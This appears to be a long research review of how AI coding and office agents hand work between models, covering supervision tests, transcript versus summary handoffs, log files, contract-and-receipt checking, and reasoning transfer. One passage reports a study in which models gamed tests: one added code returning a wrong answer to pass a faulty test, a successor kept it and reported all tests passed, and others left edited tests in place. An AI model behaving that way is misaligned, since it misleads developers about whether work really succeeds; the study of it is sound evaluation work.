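The supervisor had fewer steps to choose from, but that doesn't seem to be the reason. In 90% of its valid diagnoses after a failure, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a step at which a supervisor could also have intervened, and those diagnoses averaged +48.2.

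The timing of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions is a better explanation. In 40% of the runs, it intervened as a supervisor at an earlier step than the one it chose after the failure. In 81% of the failing runs, its intervention made the first agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Reading a policy early can help, but the first agent still has to apply it correctly many steps later, and by then the supervisor has used its only intervention.

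Part of the gap may therefore come from a strategy that suits this test badly. If GPT-6.1 Sol could intervene again, making the agent read the policy first might be sensible. Canale and Soulis used only one set of instructions for supervisors, so their results don't show whether telling GPT-6.1 Sol to wait would close the gap. Each model supervised each run only once, so the intervals don't include variation between attempts.

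Canale and Soulis also say that ranking models by how well they diagnose failures afterward would have led to the wrong choice of supervisors. Their results support this only in part. Among the four models that took both tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest on each, so a developer who picked the best diagnoser would also have got the best supervisor. But picking the second-best diagnoser, GPT-6.1 Sol, would have meant getting the worst supervisor of the four. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has no score for diagnosis after a failure, so it can't be included in this comparison.

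The evidence justifies testing a model as a supervisor before using it as one. However, it covers only four models and includes only one clear difference, so it is too limited to show that diagnosis and supervision are generally separate skills.

### How far the results apply

OpsWorld is one simulated office, and two of its three kinds of task produced nearly all the failures. Real companies often have no program that can check the final result to the cent. *ReplayRCA* hasn't been peer reviewed. Canale and Soulis released the code but share the failed runs and recorded diagnoses only on request.

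The +51.3-point figure also doesn't describe a developer's average failed run, because the filter kept failures that usually recurred. An average failed run might succeed on a second attempt without any diagnosis.

The first agents were small models, so it is unclear whether second agents would do as well with stronger models' failures. Canale and Soulis looked for such failures by running Qwen 3.8 Flash three times on each of 70 late-delivery tasks. Only three failures recurred on fresh attempts. When they restarted those runs from the first irreversible action, Qwen succeeded without help in three or four of five continuations, so none qualified for the benchmark. When an agent is this reliable, a developer may do better to rerun a failed task first and ask for a diagnosis only if the agent fails again.

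## Switching models in the middle of a coding task: the Handoff Tax study

When a cheap agent struggles, a developer can switch the session to a stronger model without diagnosing the problem. Claude Code and Codex allow this with one command. The stronger model then receives everything the cheap one wrote. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) measured how this affects the quality and cost of the work, and whether passing on less would be better.

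### How the experiment worked

The tasks were the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, which *TraceGraph* also used. For each issue, an agent edits the project's code, and tests determine whether it has fixed the issue.

Ganz and colleagues tested two pairs of models, each made up of a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. In half of the handoffs, the weak model started and the strong one took over. In the other half, the strong model started and the weak one finished, a switch a developer might make once the hard thinking seems done.

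The first model's edits always stayed on disk. The second model also received one of the following:

- **Full transcript:** the whole conversation, with no notice that the model had changed.
- **Summary by the first model:** an account of the work so far, in place of the conversation.
- **Summary by the second model:** the same, except that the second model read the transcript and wrote the summary itself.
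- **Edited files only:** the original task and a note that a previous agent's changes were still in the files.

Ganz and colleagues count the first model's reasoning as part of the full transcript, though some of it may have been lost at the switch because of vendors' rules on hidden reasoning. They didn't test leaving the transcript on disk as a log file for the second model to consult. The next section covers that approach.

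The researchers chose seven switch points based on how long the first model's runs usually last. At the 5th percentile, for example, the switch comes at the step by which the shortest 5% of runs have ended. The last switch point is at the 50th percentile. They calculated these points separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.

Even the earliest switch therefore comes fairly late. On medium tasks, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna after 8 to 11, while the solo runs used for comparison averaged about 80 steps for Haiku and 14 for Luna. By then a weak model has probably settled on an explanation of the bug, so the study provides little evidence about switching after the first few steps.

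If the first model finished before the switch point, there was no handoff, so Ganz and colleagues compared the four methods only on tasks where the switch happened under all of them. They scored each model's solo runs on the same tasks. They ran 58,000 attempts in total, one per task for each combination of models, direction, switch point and method, plus the solo runs.

### What a flawed benchmark can still show

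Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified are poor estimates of how often these models would fix a new bug. The benchmark's issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, and a faulty test can reject a correct repair.

Comparing methods on the same tasks reduces the problem. If a faulty test rejects every correct repair, the task counts as a failure for all four methods and both solo models, so it adds nothing to the differences between them.

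The experiment can't rule out an effect from memorised fixes. A strong model might recall a fix more easily from a clean start than in the middle of another model's mistaken work, which would make the transcript look more harmful than it would be on new code.

### Measuring quality and cost

Ganz and colleagues place each handoff on a scale between the weak model working alone and the strong model working alone. Quality recovery is the share of the strong model's advantage that the handoff achieves:

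quality recovery = 100 × (handoff pass rate − weak pass rate) / (strong pass rate − weak pass rate)

Cost-savings retention is the share of the weak model's price advantage that the handoff keeps:

cost-savings retention = 100 × (strong cost − handoff cost) / (strong cost − weak cost)

Haiku alone fixed 60.7% of the issues at $0.40 per task, and Opus alone fixed 79.2% at $0.72. When Opus took over with Haiku's full transcript, the pair fixed 69.2% at $1.61. This gives

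quality recovery = 100 × (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7) ≈ 46%

cost-savings retention = 100 × (0.72 − 1.61) / (0.72 − 0.40) ≈ −278%

The negative figure means that the handoff cost more than using Opus from the start.

Ganz and colleagues report 47% and −285% because they calculate each percentage at every switch point and then average the seven results, while the calculation above averages the pass rates and costs first. At the three earliest switch points, the gap between the models was 16.9 percentage points and Opus recovered 57% of it. At the four later ones, the gap was about 20 points and Opus recovered 39%. Giving all seven switch points equal weight yields (3 × 57 + 4 × 39) / 7 ≈ 47%. Averaging the pass rates first gives more weight to the later switch points, where the gap is wider and recovery is lower. Rounding costs to the nearest cent also contributes to the difference in the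 cost percentage.

### The transcript helps in one direction and hurts in the other

These are the quality recovery results:

| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Edited files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

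In both model families, withholding the earlier transcript helped a strong model that took over from a weak one and hurt a weak model that took over from a strong one.

These figures are shares of a gap, so they can make a small change look large. Removing the transcript raised the pass rate by 3.1 percentage points in handoffs from Haiku to Opus (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points in handoffs from Luna to Sol (9.2 to 15.4). In the other direction, removing the transcript lowered the pass rate by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT, and both intervals exclude zero.

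A weak model that received only the strong model's files seems to have repeated much of the strong model's investigation. After the handoff, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps with the files alone as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's summary.

Handing Opus's work to Haiku with the full transcript was a reasonable trade-off between cost and quality. The pair fixed 65.6% of the issues at $0.51, compared with 54.6% at $0.41 for Haiku alone and 75.8% at $0.85 for Opus alone. The GPT pair, in which Sol handed over to Luna, kept more of the quality but only 14% of the savings. On medium tasks, Sol handed over after 10 to 15 steps. It averaged 18 steps when working alone, so the work was often nearly finished when Luna took over.

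### Restarting with the strong model

When a weak model struggles, the developer can also discard its work and start the strong model on the original files. The next table compares restarting this way with continuing. The cost of restarting includes the cost of running the weak model before the switch.

| Method | Claude: issues fixed | Claude: cost per task | GPT: issues fixed | GPT: cost per task |
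|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Restart with the strong model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Continue, full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continue, summary by the weak model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Continue, summary by the strong model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
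| Continue, edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |

For the Claude pair, restarting was cheaper and worked better than continuing from the full transcript. Even letting Haiku finish its attempt and then running Opus from scratch would have cost only $1.12. For the GPT pair, restarting raised the share of issues fixed by about 16 percentage points but cost 15 cents more per task.

Ganz and colleagues estimated the cost of a restart, without running one, by adding the cost of the weak model's partial run to the cost of the strong model's solo run on the same task. They used the solo run's result as the restart's result. This is reasonable because a restart discards everything the weak model did.

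Continuing from Haiku's transcript was expensive mainly because the transcript was long. Haiku had taken about 47 steps on average by the switch, more than the 31 steps Opus needed for a whole task, and Opus reprocessed that history at each step. Opus took a similar number of steps either way, but each one cost 2.2 times as much with the full transcript as with Haiku's summary. Luna's transcripts were only about 10 steps long, and Luna cost about an eighth as much per task as Sol, so continuing from its transcript was still cheaper than running Sol alone.

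The cost of a handoff with only the edited files is less certain. Ganz and colleagues list it at $0.81 in one comparison and $0.94 in another on nearly the same Claude tasks, although no other method's cost changed by more than a cent. At $0.94, restarting would be cheaper as well as better.

Hard tasks may be an exception. On the hardest Claude tasks, the three methods that withheld the transcript cost less than Opus alone and recovered 65% to 74% of the quality gap. But this subset had only about 24 tasks per switch point, and Ganz and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

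### Does the strong model anchor on the weak model's mistakes?

Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model might anchor on a weak model's mistakes, accepting the weak model's explanation and building on it instead of looking afresh. In the invented run, that explanation would be the claim about `discount.py`. If the strong model received only the edited files and the user's request, it would probably begin by running all twelve tests.

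They didn't test this explanation directly, and they call their interpretations of the mechanism descriptive. Some of their results support it more than others.

The GPT step counts fit this explanation well. Sol took 17 steps working alone. After Luna's 10 or so steps, it took about 7 more with the full transcript, 8 with Luna's summary and 15 with only the files. When given the transcript or summary, Sol seems to have skipped much of its own investigation, and it fixed far fewer issues. The main problem is more likely to be Luna's account of the bug than the length of the text, because a summary can preserve that account, and Luna's summary recovered almost as little quality as its full transcript.

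The Claude results are less clear. Opus took about 27 further steps whether it had the full transcript or only the files. It did nearly as well with Haiku's summary as with the files alone, which suggests that the length of Haiku's transcript could be part of the problem. But Opus recovered only 49% when it summarised the transcript itself and worked from that summary, so length doesn't explain everything.

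The timing of the switch offers some evidence that a longer transcript from a weak model did more harm than a longer period of editing by that model. With the full transcript, Opus recovered 57% of the gap after earlier switches and 39% after later ones, while Sol's recovery fell from 44% to 30%. With only the files, recovery fell less, from 69% to 60% for Opus and from 87% to 82% for Sol.

The strong model might also rely on the transcript because it treats the earlier messages as its own. To test this, Ganz and colleagues told Opus that an agent running a different model had written them. The pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, still below the 72.1% that Opus reached on the same tasks when it was given only the files. But they didn't tell Opus that the other model was weaker or that its work might be wrong, so a more pointed warning might help more.

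Mistakes can also survive in the files. The share of issues fixed was 6.8 percentage points higher when restarting from the original files than when continuing from Haiku's edited files, and 4.0 points higher than when continuing from Luna's.

A weak model's transcript doesn't always hold a strong model back. Ganz and colleagues also tested full-transcript handoffs in conversations where a user reveals a task's requirements one at a time, and Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap. Neither model could complete the task before the last requirement arrived, so the model that took over made the decisive attempt.

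On difficult web research questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after taking over from Luna. Perhaps a page Luna found is easier to reuse than Luna's theory about a bug. Even so, Luna's 23 steps of research shortened Sol's work by only three steps on average, and continuing cost more than restarting. Ganz and colleagues didn't test summaries or handoffs without the transcript on these tasks, so Sol might have done as well without the full transcript.

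### Noticing a mistake and keeping it

The second model sometimes identifies the first model's mistake but leaves it in place, so anchoring is not always a failure to detect the mistake.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave models sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The second model had to check the work, repair it, tell its team about the problem and make no false claims about the work. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat.

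In one case, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. When Claude Opus 5.5 took over, it called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. When GPT-6 Astra took over instead, it deleted the line and left the faulty test failing. In a similar task, where the earlier model had changed the test itself, Opus 5.5 restored the original test and Astra left the edited one in place, so neither model was reliably better at undoing a cheat.

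Wu and colleagues then showed the second model a diff, which lists the changes to the files. An edited test survived in 1 of 18 runs with the diff, compared with 17 without it. But code written to cheat on a particular input survived in 16 of 24 runs with the diff and 22 without it. The diff may make tampering with a test obvious, but removing the cheating code means accepting that a test will fail.

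This experiment didn't compare takeovers with and without the transcript, so it can't show that the transcript caused the second model to keep the cheat. A tendency to make every test pass could explain this on its own. The experiment does show that finding an inherited mistake and repairing it are separate problems for a developer to check.

### Copying habits as well as mistakes

A transcript also shows the first model's way of working, which the second model may imitate. Choi, Hwang and colleagues studied this in *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), using series of tasks in which later decisions depend on earlier ones, such as buying several compatible products within a budget. Each task was a separate session, and the model changed between sessions. They used open models so that the second model could receive the first model's full reasoning.

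Models generally did better when they inherited a stronger model's history than when they continued from their own, and worse when they inherited a weaker model's.

Inherited errors could explain this, because a weaker model fails more of the early tasks. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects were smaller but mostly kept the same direction. The correlation between the models' difference in ability and the change in performance was 0.91, compared with 0.93 in the full set. This control isn't perfect, because histories with the same outcomes can still differ in other ways, such as which products the model bought.

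Inheriting another model's history also changed the second model's behaviour. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. In one example of the opposite switch, Qwen3.5-4B wrote detailed search queries and bought the right product after inheriting the larger model's history. With its own history, it wrote shorter queries and bought the wrong product, although both histories recorded the same correct purchases.

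Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these changes don't prove that copied habits caused the differences in performance. But copied habits could also explain the coding results, because Opus may investigate less carefully after reading dozens of Haiku's steps, even if it doesn't adopt Haiku's diagnosis. Removing the transcript removes both the diagnosis and the example of how Haiku works, so Ganz and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

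For the Qwen pair, Choi and colleagues also tested replacing each earlier session with a summary. When the larger model took over, it completed 23.7% of later tasks with the raw history and 29.9% with summaries, though it did better when it had handled every session itself. When the smaller model took over, summaries lowered its completion rate from 28.6% to 14.7%. Removing only the reasoning lowered it to 12.5%, so the larger model's reasoning probably contained something the smaller one needed.

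This suggests a rule for agents that switch models repeatedly. When the strong model takes over, it receives summaries of the weak model's sessions, but its own earlier sessions are left as they are. When the weak model takes over, it receives the history unchanged. Choi and colleagues tested this rule on 16 combinations of task, model pair and starting order. It beat passing on the raw history in all 16, and in 11 it beat a version that also summarised the strong model's sessions.

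### Starting from part of a successful or failed run

The direction experiments vary which model wrote the transcript, whereas *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) varies whether the earlier run succeeded. The agents in that study worked on scientific tasks, including training a model to predict material properties and identifying an unknown compound from its spectra.

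The researchers chose tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, and started new attempts from part of an earlier attempt at the same task. This part was either the first one or two steps, or everything except the last one or two. The harness reran the old tool calls to rebuild the state, and the agent continued from there. It was not told that the opening steps came from a previous run. Each condition had 15 attempts per task.

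For tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as training the prediction model, seeding an attempt with one or two steps from a successful run was enough to improve on an unseeded one. Seeds from failed runs did little harm, and success rates on the prediction task stayed at 40% or above.

By contrast, when the agent had to form and test hypotheses, as in identifying a compound, its success rate rose only when it received nearly all of a successful run. When it received nearly all of a failed run, it succeeded in at most 12% of attempts. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that mistaken reasoning "strongly anchors the agent".

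Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but where the seed ends also matters. A run missing only its last step or two has often nearly settled on an answer. A successful seed of that length may nearly reveal the solution, while a failed one leaves the agent little to do except submit the wrong answer.

The rebuilt state may also be part of the cause. In the tasks where agents identify dissolved metals, the sample is limited. A failed run may have used most of it on uninformative tests, and replaying those steps uses it up again, so an agent that spots the mistake may have too little left to test a better idea. To measure the effect of the reasoning alone, the researchers would need to restore the same state with and without the transcript, as Ganz and colleagues did with the edited files.

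## Passing the record on as a log file, notes or receipts

Ganz and colleagues found that a strong model taking over from a weak one did better without the weak model's transcript. Instead of omitting the transcript or loading all of it into the second agent's prompt, a developer can leave it on disk as a log file, have a model write notes under fixed headings, or pass on records that prove which actions succeeded. Each of these might save the second agent effort or help it finish more tasks, but a method that does one doesn't always do the other.

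### The cost of finding out what happened

A second agent that takes over the invented run with only the files has to rerun the tests, notice that somebody changed `discount.py`, and guess why. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) calls this extra work a rediscovery cost and measures it on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, started each task. KC and Budathoki froze its work at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, the second agent received the task, the files and one of the following:

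- **Repository only:** nothing else.
- **Transcript:** everything the first agent had done so far.
- **Summary notes:** a free-form account written by a model.
- **Structured notes:** fixed fields, such as the changed files, the last test command and its result, remaining doubts, and the recommended next action. Software filled in some of the fields from the logs, and a model wrote the rest.

Every prompt to the second agent included a warning that an earlier agent had worked on the repository and an instruction to check any account of that work. The second agents were Qwen again, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of prompt tokens per takeover.

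| What the second agent received | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens | Gemma: solved | Gemma: tokens | Devstral: solved | Devstral: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% | 1.63M | 42.5% | 738k | 34.3% | 3.94M |
| Transcript | 52.5% | 811k | 49.2% | 300k | 49.2% | 1.66M |
| Summary notes | 51.4% | 602k | 44.2% | 319k | 43.6% | 2.30M |
| Structured notes | 50.8% | 660k | 43.6% | 317k | 44.8% | 2.30M |

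All three kinds of record cut total prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. The transcript made the first prompt about twelve times as long but still reduced the total, because the second agent needed far fewer steps. The median number of recorded events (actions and tool results) fell by 57–59% with the transcript and by 20–46% with notes.

These savings don't include the tokens used to write the notes. But the writer had to read the transcript only once and could produce at most 1,600 tokens, so including them would only slightly reduce savings of more than 400,000 tokens.

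### Why the solved rate rose less

The transcript raised the solved rate for all three models, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. With notes, only Devstral's gain was statistically significant.

One reason is that 61 of the 181 repositories already passed the official tests at the handoff. The second agent could only preserve that work or break it, and with the files alone it preserved 77% to 95% of it, depending on the model. Another 110 repositories were unfinished. The second agents solved 14% to 24% of these with the files alone and 24% to 28% with whichever record worked best for each model. Knowing what the first agent tried saves the second from repeating it, but the second still has to work out the fix.

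Summary notes helped Devstral mostly by keeping it from spoiling finished work. Of the net gain of 17 successes, 13 were on repositories that were already correct and only three were on unfinished ones.

KC and Budathoki found that the transcript helped more when the first agent had seen a test fail and edited the code in response. In those cases, it raised the solved rate by 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, though these figures come from only 31 handoff points. This makes sense because the files alone can't show which test failed or why the first agent made its last edit.

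Notes can lose the same evidence. On one task from pytest, a Python testing tool, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the code had passed its tests. Qwen failed with those notes but succeeded with either the transcript or the summary. On a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the structured notes led to success, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and what was doubtful about the partial fix. Each result came from a single attempt, so chance may explain part of the difference.

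The transcript's benefit here seems to contradict Ganz and colleagues' results, possibly because their strong models were taking over from much weaker ones. Gemma and Devstral seem to be no stronger than Qwen, since they solved fewer tasks from the same files. *Handoff Debt* doesn't test restarting from the original files, so it shows that continuing takes less work with a record, but not that continuing is better than restarting.

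### Notes against a shortened transcript

If the whole transcript doesn't fit, a harness can keep only the most recent part or replace the transcript with notes. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal length. GPT-4.1 wrote notes on the established facts, the decisions, the actions already taken and the remaining work. Six models then continued 739 synthetic tasks. In some, the first agent had already updated the address on an order, and the second agent had to recognise this and not repeat the update.

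The second agent met every requirement on 28% to 45% of tasks when given the recent part of the transcript, 37% to 52% when given notes, and 42% to 58% when given the full history. For all six models, notes worked better than the recent part alone but not as well as the full history.

The researchers built the tasks to depend on earlier history, which puts the truncated transcript at a disadvantage. Still, important evidence often comes early. In a separate test, the second agent had to find the code relevant to a real bug. In 217 of 300 cases, the names of relevant files appeared only in the earlier part of the history.

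A harness can also give the second agent short notes and keep the full record available. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a design for moving work between coding agents, a new agent starts with short files that cover the handoff, the current state, past decisions and open tasks. It reads selected parts of the event log only when it needs them.

### A log file instead of a long prompt

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a searchable log works better than a transcript in the prompt. With **in-context transfer**, the second agent receives the earlier messages, tool calls and results as its own conversation history. With **log-file transfer**, it starts a new session with the original task and the location of a file with one record per turn. It can search the file with ordinary commands and is told to read the last records first. In both cases, the second agent inherits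 the first agent's files.

The cheap model was Qwen3.8-27B, which a developer can run locally. The expensive models were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran each first agent to the end, then restored its workspace at chosen points and let the second agent continue from there. These are the results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, when the handoff came 75% of the way through the first agent's run:

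| First agent → second agent | Transcript in context | Log file | Expensive model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → GLM | 38.9%, $2.61 | 53.1%, $1.87 | 61.1%, $3.16 |
| Qwen → Kimi | 37.2%, $5.76 | 50.4%, $2.52 | 73.5%, $4.73 |
| Qwen → GPT | 58.4%, $8.84 | 67.3%, $5.74 | 68.1%, $5.32 |
| GLM → Qwen | 62.8%, $2.07 | 59.3%, $2.07 | 61.1%, $3.16 |
| Kimi → Qwen | 76.1%, $3.34 | 76.1%, $3.34 | 73.5%, $4.73 |
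| GPT → Qwen | 66.4%, $3.65 | 67.3%, $3.65 | 68.1%, $5.32 |

When Kimi took over from Qwen with the transcript in its prompt, it cost more than when it did the whole task alone, and it solved about half as many tasks. Giving it the transcript as a log file instead cut the cost by more than half, and Kimi solved 15 more tasks. It still scored 23 points lower than it did alone, so the better format didn't make up for Qwen's poor start.

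The pattern held across both test sets and two handoff points. In the 12 comparisons where an expensive model took over from Qwen, it solved more tasks with the log file in 10 and cost less with it in 11. When Qwen took over from an expensive model, it did better with the transcript in context in 8 of 12 comparisons. It did better with the log file in three, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the first agent. The researchers suspect this is because OpenAI hides that model's full reasoning, which makes its transcript less useful.

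It isn't clear why the log file helps a stronger second agent. The agent might find useful facts in the log without absorbing Qwen's whole line of thought, or it might mostly ignore the log and benefit from a fresh start. *AgentBaton* has no condition with the files alone, without the log, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Recognising when work is ready to hand over

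Starting with the expensive model worked better. When Kimi handed over to Qwen 45% of the way through its run, the pair solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks and cost 61.5% less than Kimi alone. Kimi alone solved 73.5%, and Qwen alone solved 29.2%.

To find out what makes such a handoff succeed, Li, Jiang and colleagues examined runs in which Qwen failed after an earlier handoff but succeeded after the next one. They identified three signs of readiness:

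1. The first agent has produced a substantial piece of work, such as a program that runs.
2. It has tested or inspected that work and received a relevant result.
3. The remaining work is narrow, such as fixing a particular fault or checking the output.

Even a bad test result can help the second agent. In one task, GLM had written a file compressor whose output crashed the decompressor. Qwen took over then and failed. By the next handoff point, GLM had traced the crash to the way the program encoded signs and numbers but hadn't fixed it. When Qwen took over from there, it rewrote the encoder and succeeded.

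The researchers then described these signs to the expensive models and asked them to hand over when they saw them. Kimi did not hand over on any of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, and GLM did on only six. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over on every task, but the average cost fell only from $5.32 to $3.75.

Kimi's result also suggests that these scores are noisy. It solved 64.6% of the tasks with the handover instruction and 73.5% without it, even though it never handed over. Either the instruction lowered the score, or separate sets of runs can differ by nine points. GLM working alone also scored 61.1% in one comparison and 69.0% in another at the same reasoning setting. Gaps of a few points in this study are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

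Since prompting didn't work, the researchers trained a small model, AgentBaton, to read the transcript after every turn and decide whether the work was ready. To create the training labels, Codex reviewed 4,000 finished transcripts and marked the earliest point that showed all three signs.

Across 11 pairs of models and two test sets, it cut costs by an average of 65.9% compared with using the expensive model alone. That figure counts Qwen as free because it runs locally, but the average saving was still about 64% for the pairs in which the paid model GPT-5.6 Luna took over.

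In 12 of the 22 comparisons, the pair's solve rate matched or beat the expensive model's or was less than 5% lower, and in the other ten the drop was larger. The best result came when Claude Opus 5 handed over to Luna on DeepSWE, where the pair solved 76.1% of the tasks for $2.92, while Opus alone solved 67.3% for $9.91.

The savings are less impressive on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, because Luna alone solved 82.2% of them at seven cents per task. Three of the five pairs in which an expensive model handed over to Luna did no better than that and cost roughly five to nine times as much. A developer should therefore compare a pair with its cheap model alone as well as with its expensive one.

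It is also uncertain how much the detector's timing matters. The researchers tried handing over after a fixed number of turns, equal to the detector's average. In each of four comparisons, the share of tasks solved was 2.7 to 4.5 points lower than with the detector, and the cost was slightly lower. The differences in tasks solved are within the variation seen elsewhere in the study, so much of the saving may come from letting the expensive model start and the cheaper one finish.

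### The invoice that is already paid

A second agent can't discard a payment and start again, as a developer can with the first agent's code edits. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. Another model takes over before the agent sends the receipt.

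The second agent must not pay again, switch to another invoice, or report success before it has sent the receipt. The transcript may contain all of this, but it doesn't force the second agent to act on it. A safety check on each action could block a second payment, but it couldn't detect that the agent never tried to send the receipt.

Deng and colleagues separate what is settled from what is still owed. Let F be the fixed progress: choices the user has accepted and actions that have taken effect. Let O be the **obligations**, which are the parts of the request that remain unfinished. A valid continuation σ from the current state s must satisfy

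Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

The steps must work from the current state, preserve what has already been decided or done, and complete what is still required. In the example, F contains the choice of INV-42 and its payment, and O contains the delivery of the receipt.

The evidence for a completed action is a **trusted receipt**, a record returned by the tool itself, such as a payment service's confirmation. An agent's statement that it paid doesn't count. In the invented coding run, test output showing twelve passes could count as a receipt, but the first agent's claim that the tests pass wouldn't.

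Deng and colleagues' system, CFRC, uses these ideas in three stages:

1. Before the second agent proposes anything, CFRC writes a contract that lists the fixed progress and the obligations. The second agent can't change this contract, so it can't drop an obligation by forgetting to mention it.
2. The second agent proposes all the remaining steps, working on a copy of the environment where one is available. CFRC records how the steps depend on one another. For example, the delivery check must use the message number that the real e-mail service returns, since the number from the copy would be wrong.
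3. CFRC checks the whole plan against the contract before allowing any change to the real environment. It then runs the plan and accepts an obligation as complete only when a matching receipt arrives from the real tool.

If a step fails after CFRC has started making real changes, the attempt ends. CFRC doesn't undo the changes, so a later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

### What the guarantee covers

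Deng and colleagues prove that if CFRC reports success, the continuation preserved the progress and completed the obligations listed in the contract. They assume that CFRC records the proposed plan faithfully, that the tool descriptions and checks are sound, that the receipts are valid, and that nothing else interferes during the handoff.

The guarantee covers the user's actual request only if the contract is also complete. If CFRC leaves the receipt out of the contract, the second agent can satisfy every condition without sending the receipt. The guarantee is only that a reported success meets the contract, not that CFRC will find a valid plan.

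In practice, CFRC's weak point is that it can miss obligations. For some tasks, fixed rules derive the obligations from the request and the tool descriptions, but for conversations with customers a language model has to extract them. In an audit, CFRC identified 62 of 68 obligations that required a lasting change. The six it missed were updates that the request implied but didn't name. Later checks caught four of these omissions, but in the other two cases CFRC reported success on unfinished work.

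The checks on actions did better. Auditors found no unsupported changes in 50 plans CFRC had approved, and only two of the 43 plans it rejected were acceptable.

### Results with receipts

Deng and colleagues tested CFRC in five simulated environments, including customer service for an airline and a shop. With GPT-5.4-mini as the first agent and GPT-5.5 as the second, CFRC completed 70.8% of the tasks on average, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, and cost 34.6% as much. With GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol in those roles, it completed 70.8%, compared with 70.0% for Sol alone, and cost 22.0% as much.

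Compared with using the strong model from the start, then, CFRC saved money and left success about the same. Compared with an ordinary handoff, it improved both. This table adds the stages one at a time for the first pair:

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
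| With the contract, a complete plan and checked execution | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The direct takeover did little better than GPT-5.4-mini alone, which completed about 58.5%. The contract accounts for most of the saving, and the last stage increases success the most.

CFRC didn't always match the strong model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started and Sol took over, the pair scored five points lower than Sol alone and cost 57.4% as much. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the first agent's work. CFRC preserves choices the user has accepted, even unwise ones, so a poor early choice can survive the handoff.

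The method also depends on tools that describe their effects and return reliable records. A tool can confirm an action such as a payment, but not that an agent has understood the cause of a bug. For coding work, receipts could show which tests ran and what they returned, but the second agent would still need to diagnose the bug.

### Does the reasoning itself transfer?

Notes and receipts mostly record facts about past actions. A reasoning trace, when the vendor makes it available, might also convey a way of solving the problem. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the reasoning of three open models to four weaker ones. The problems came from AIME (a mathematics competition), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

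With the complete trace, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. On their own, the weaker models scored 16% to 46% on AIME.

But a complete trace usually contains the answer, so the weaker model may only have copied it. To check, Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one by one. After each one, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first.

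When the models had to answer immediately on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, which looks like copying. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before that point. This figure overstates how much the trace helped if it includes problems the models could solve without one.

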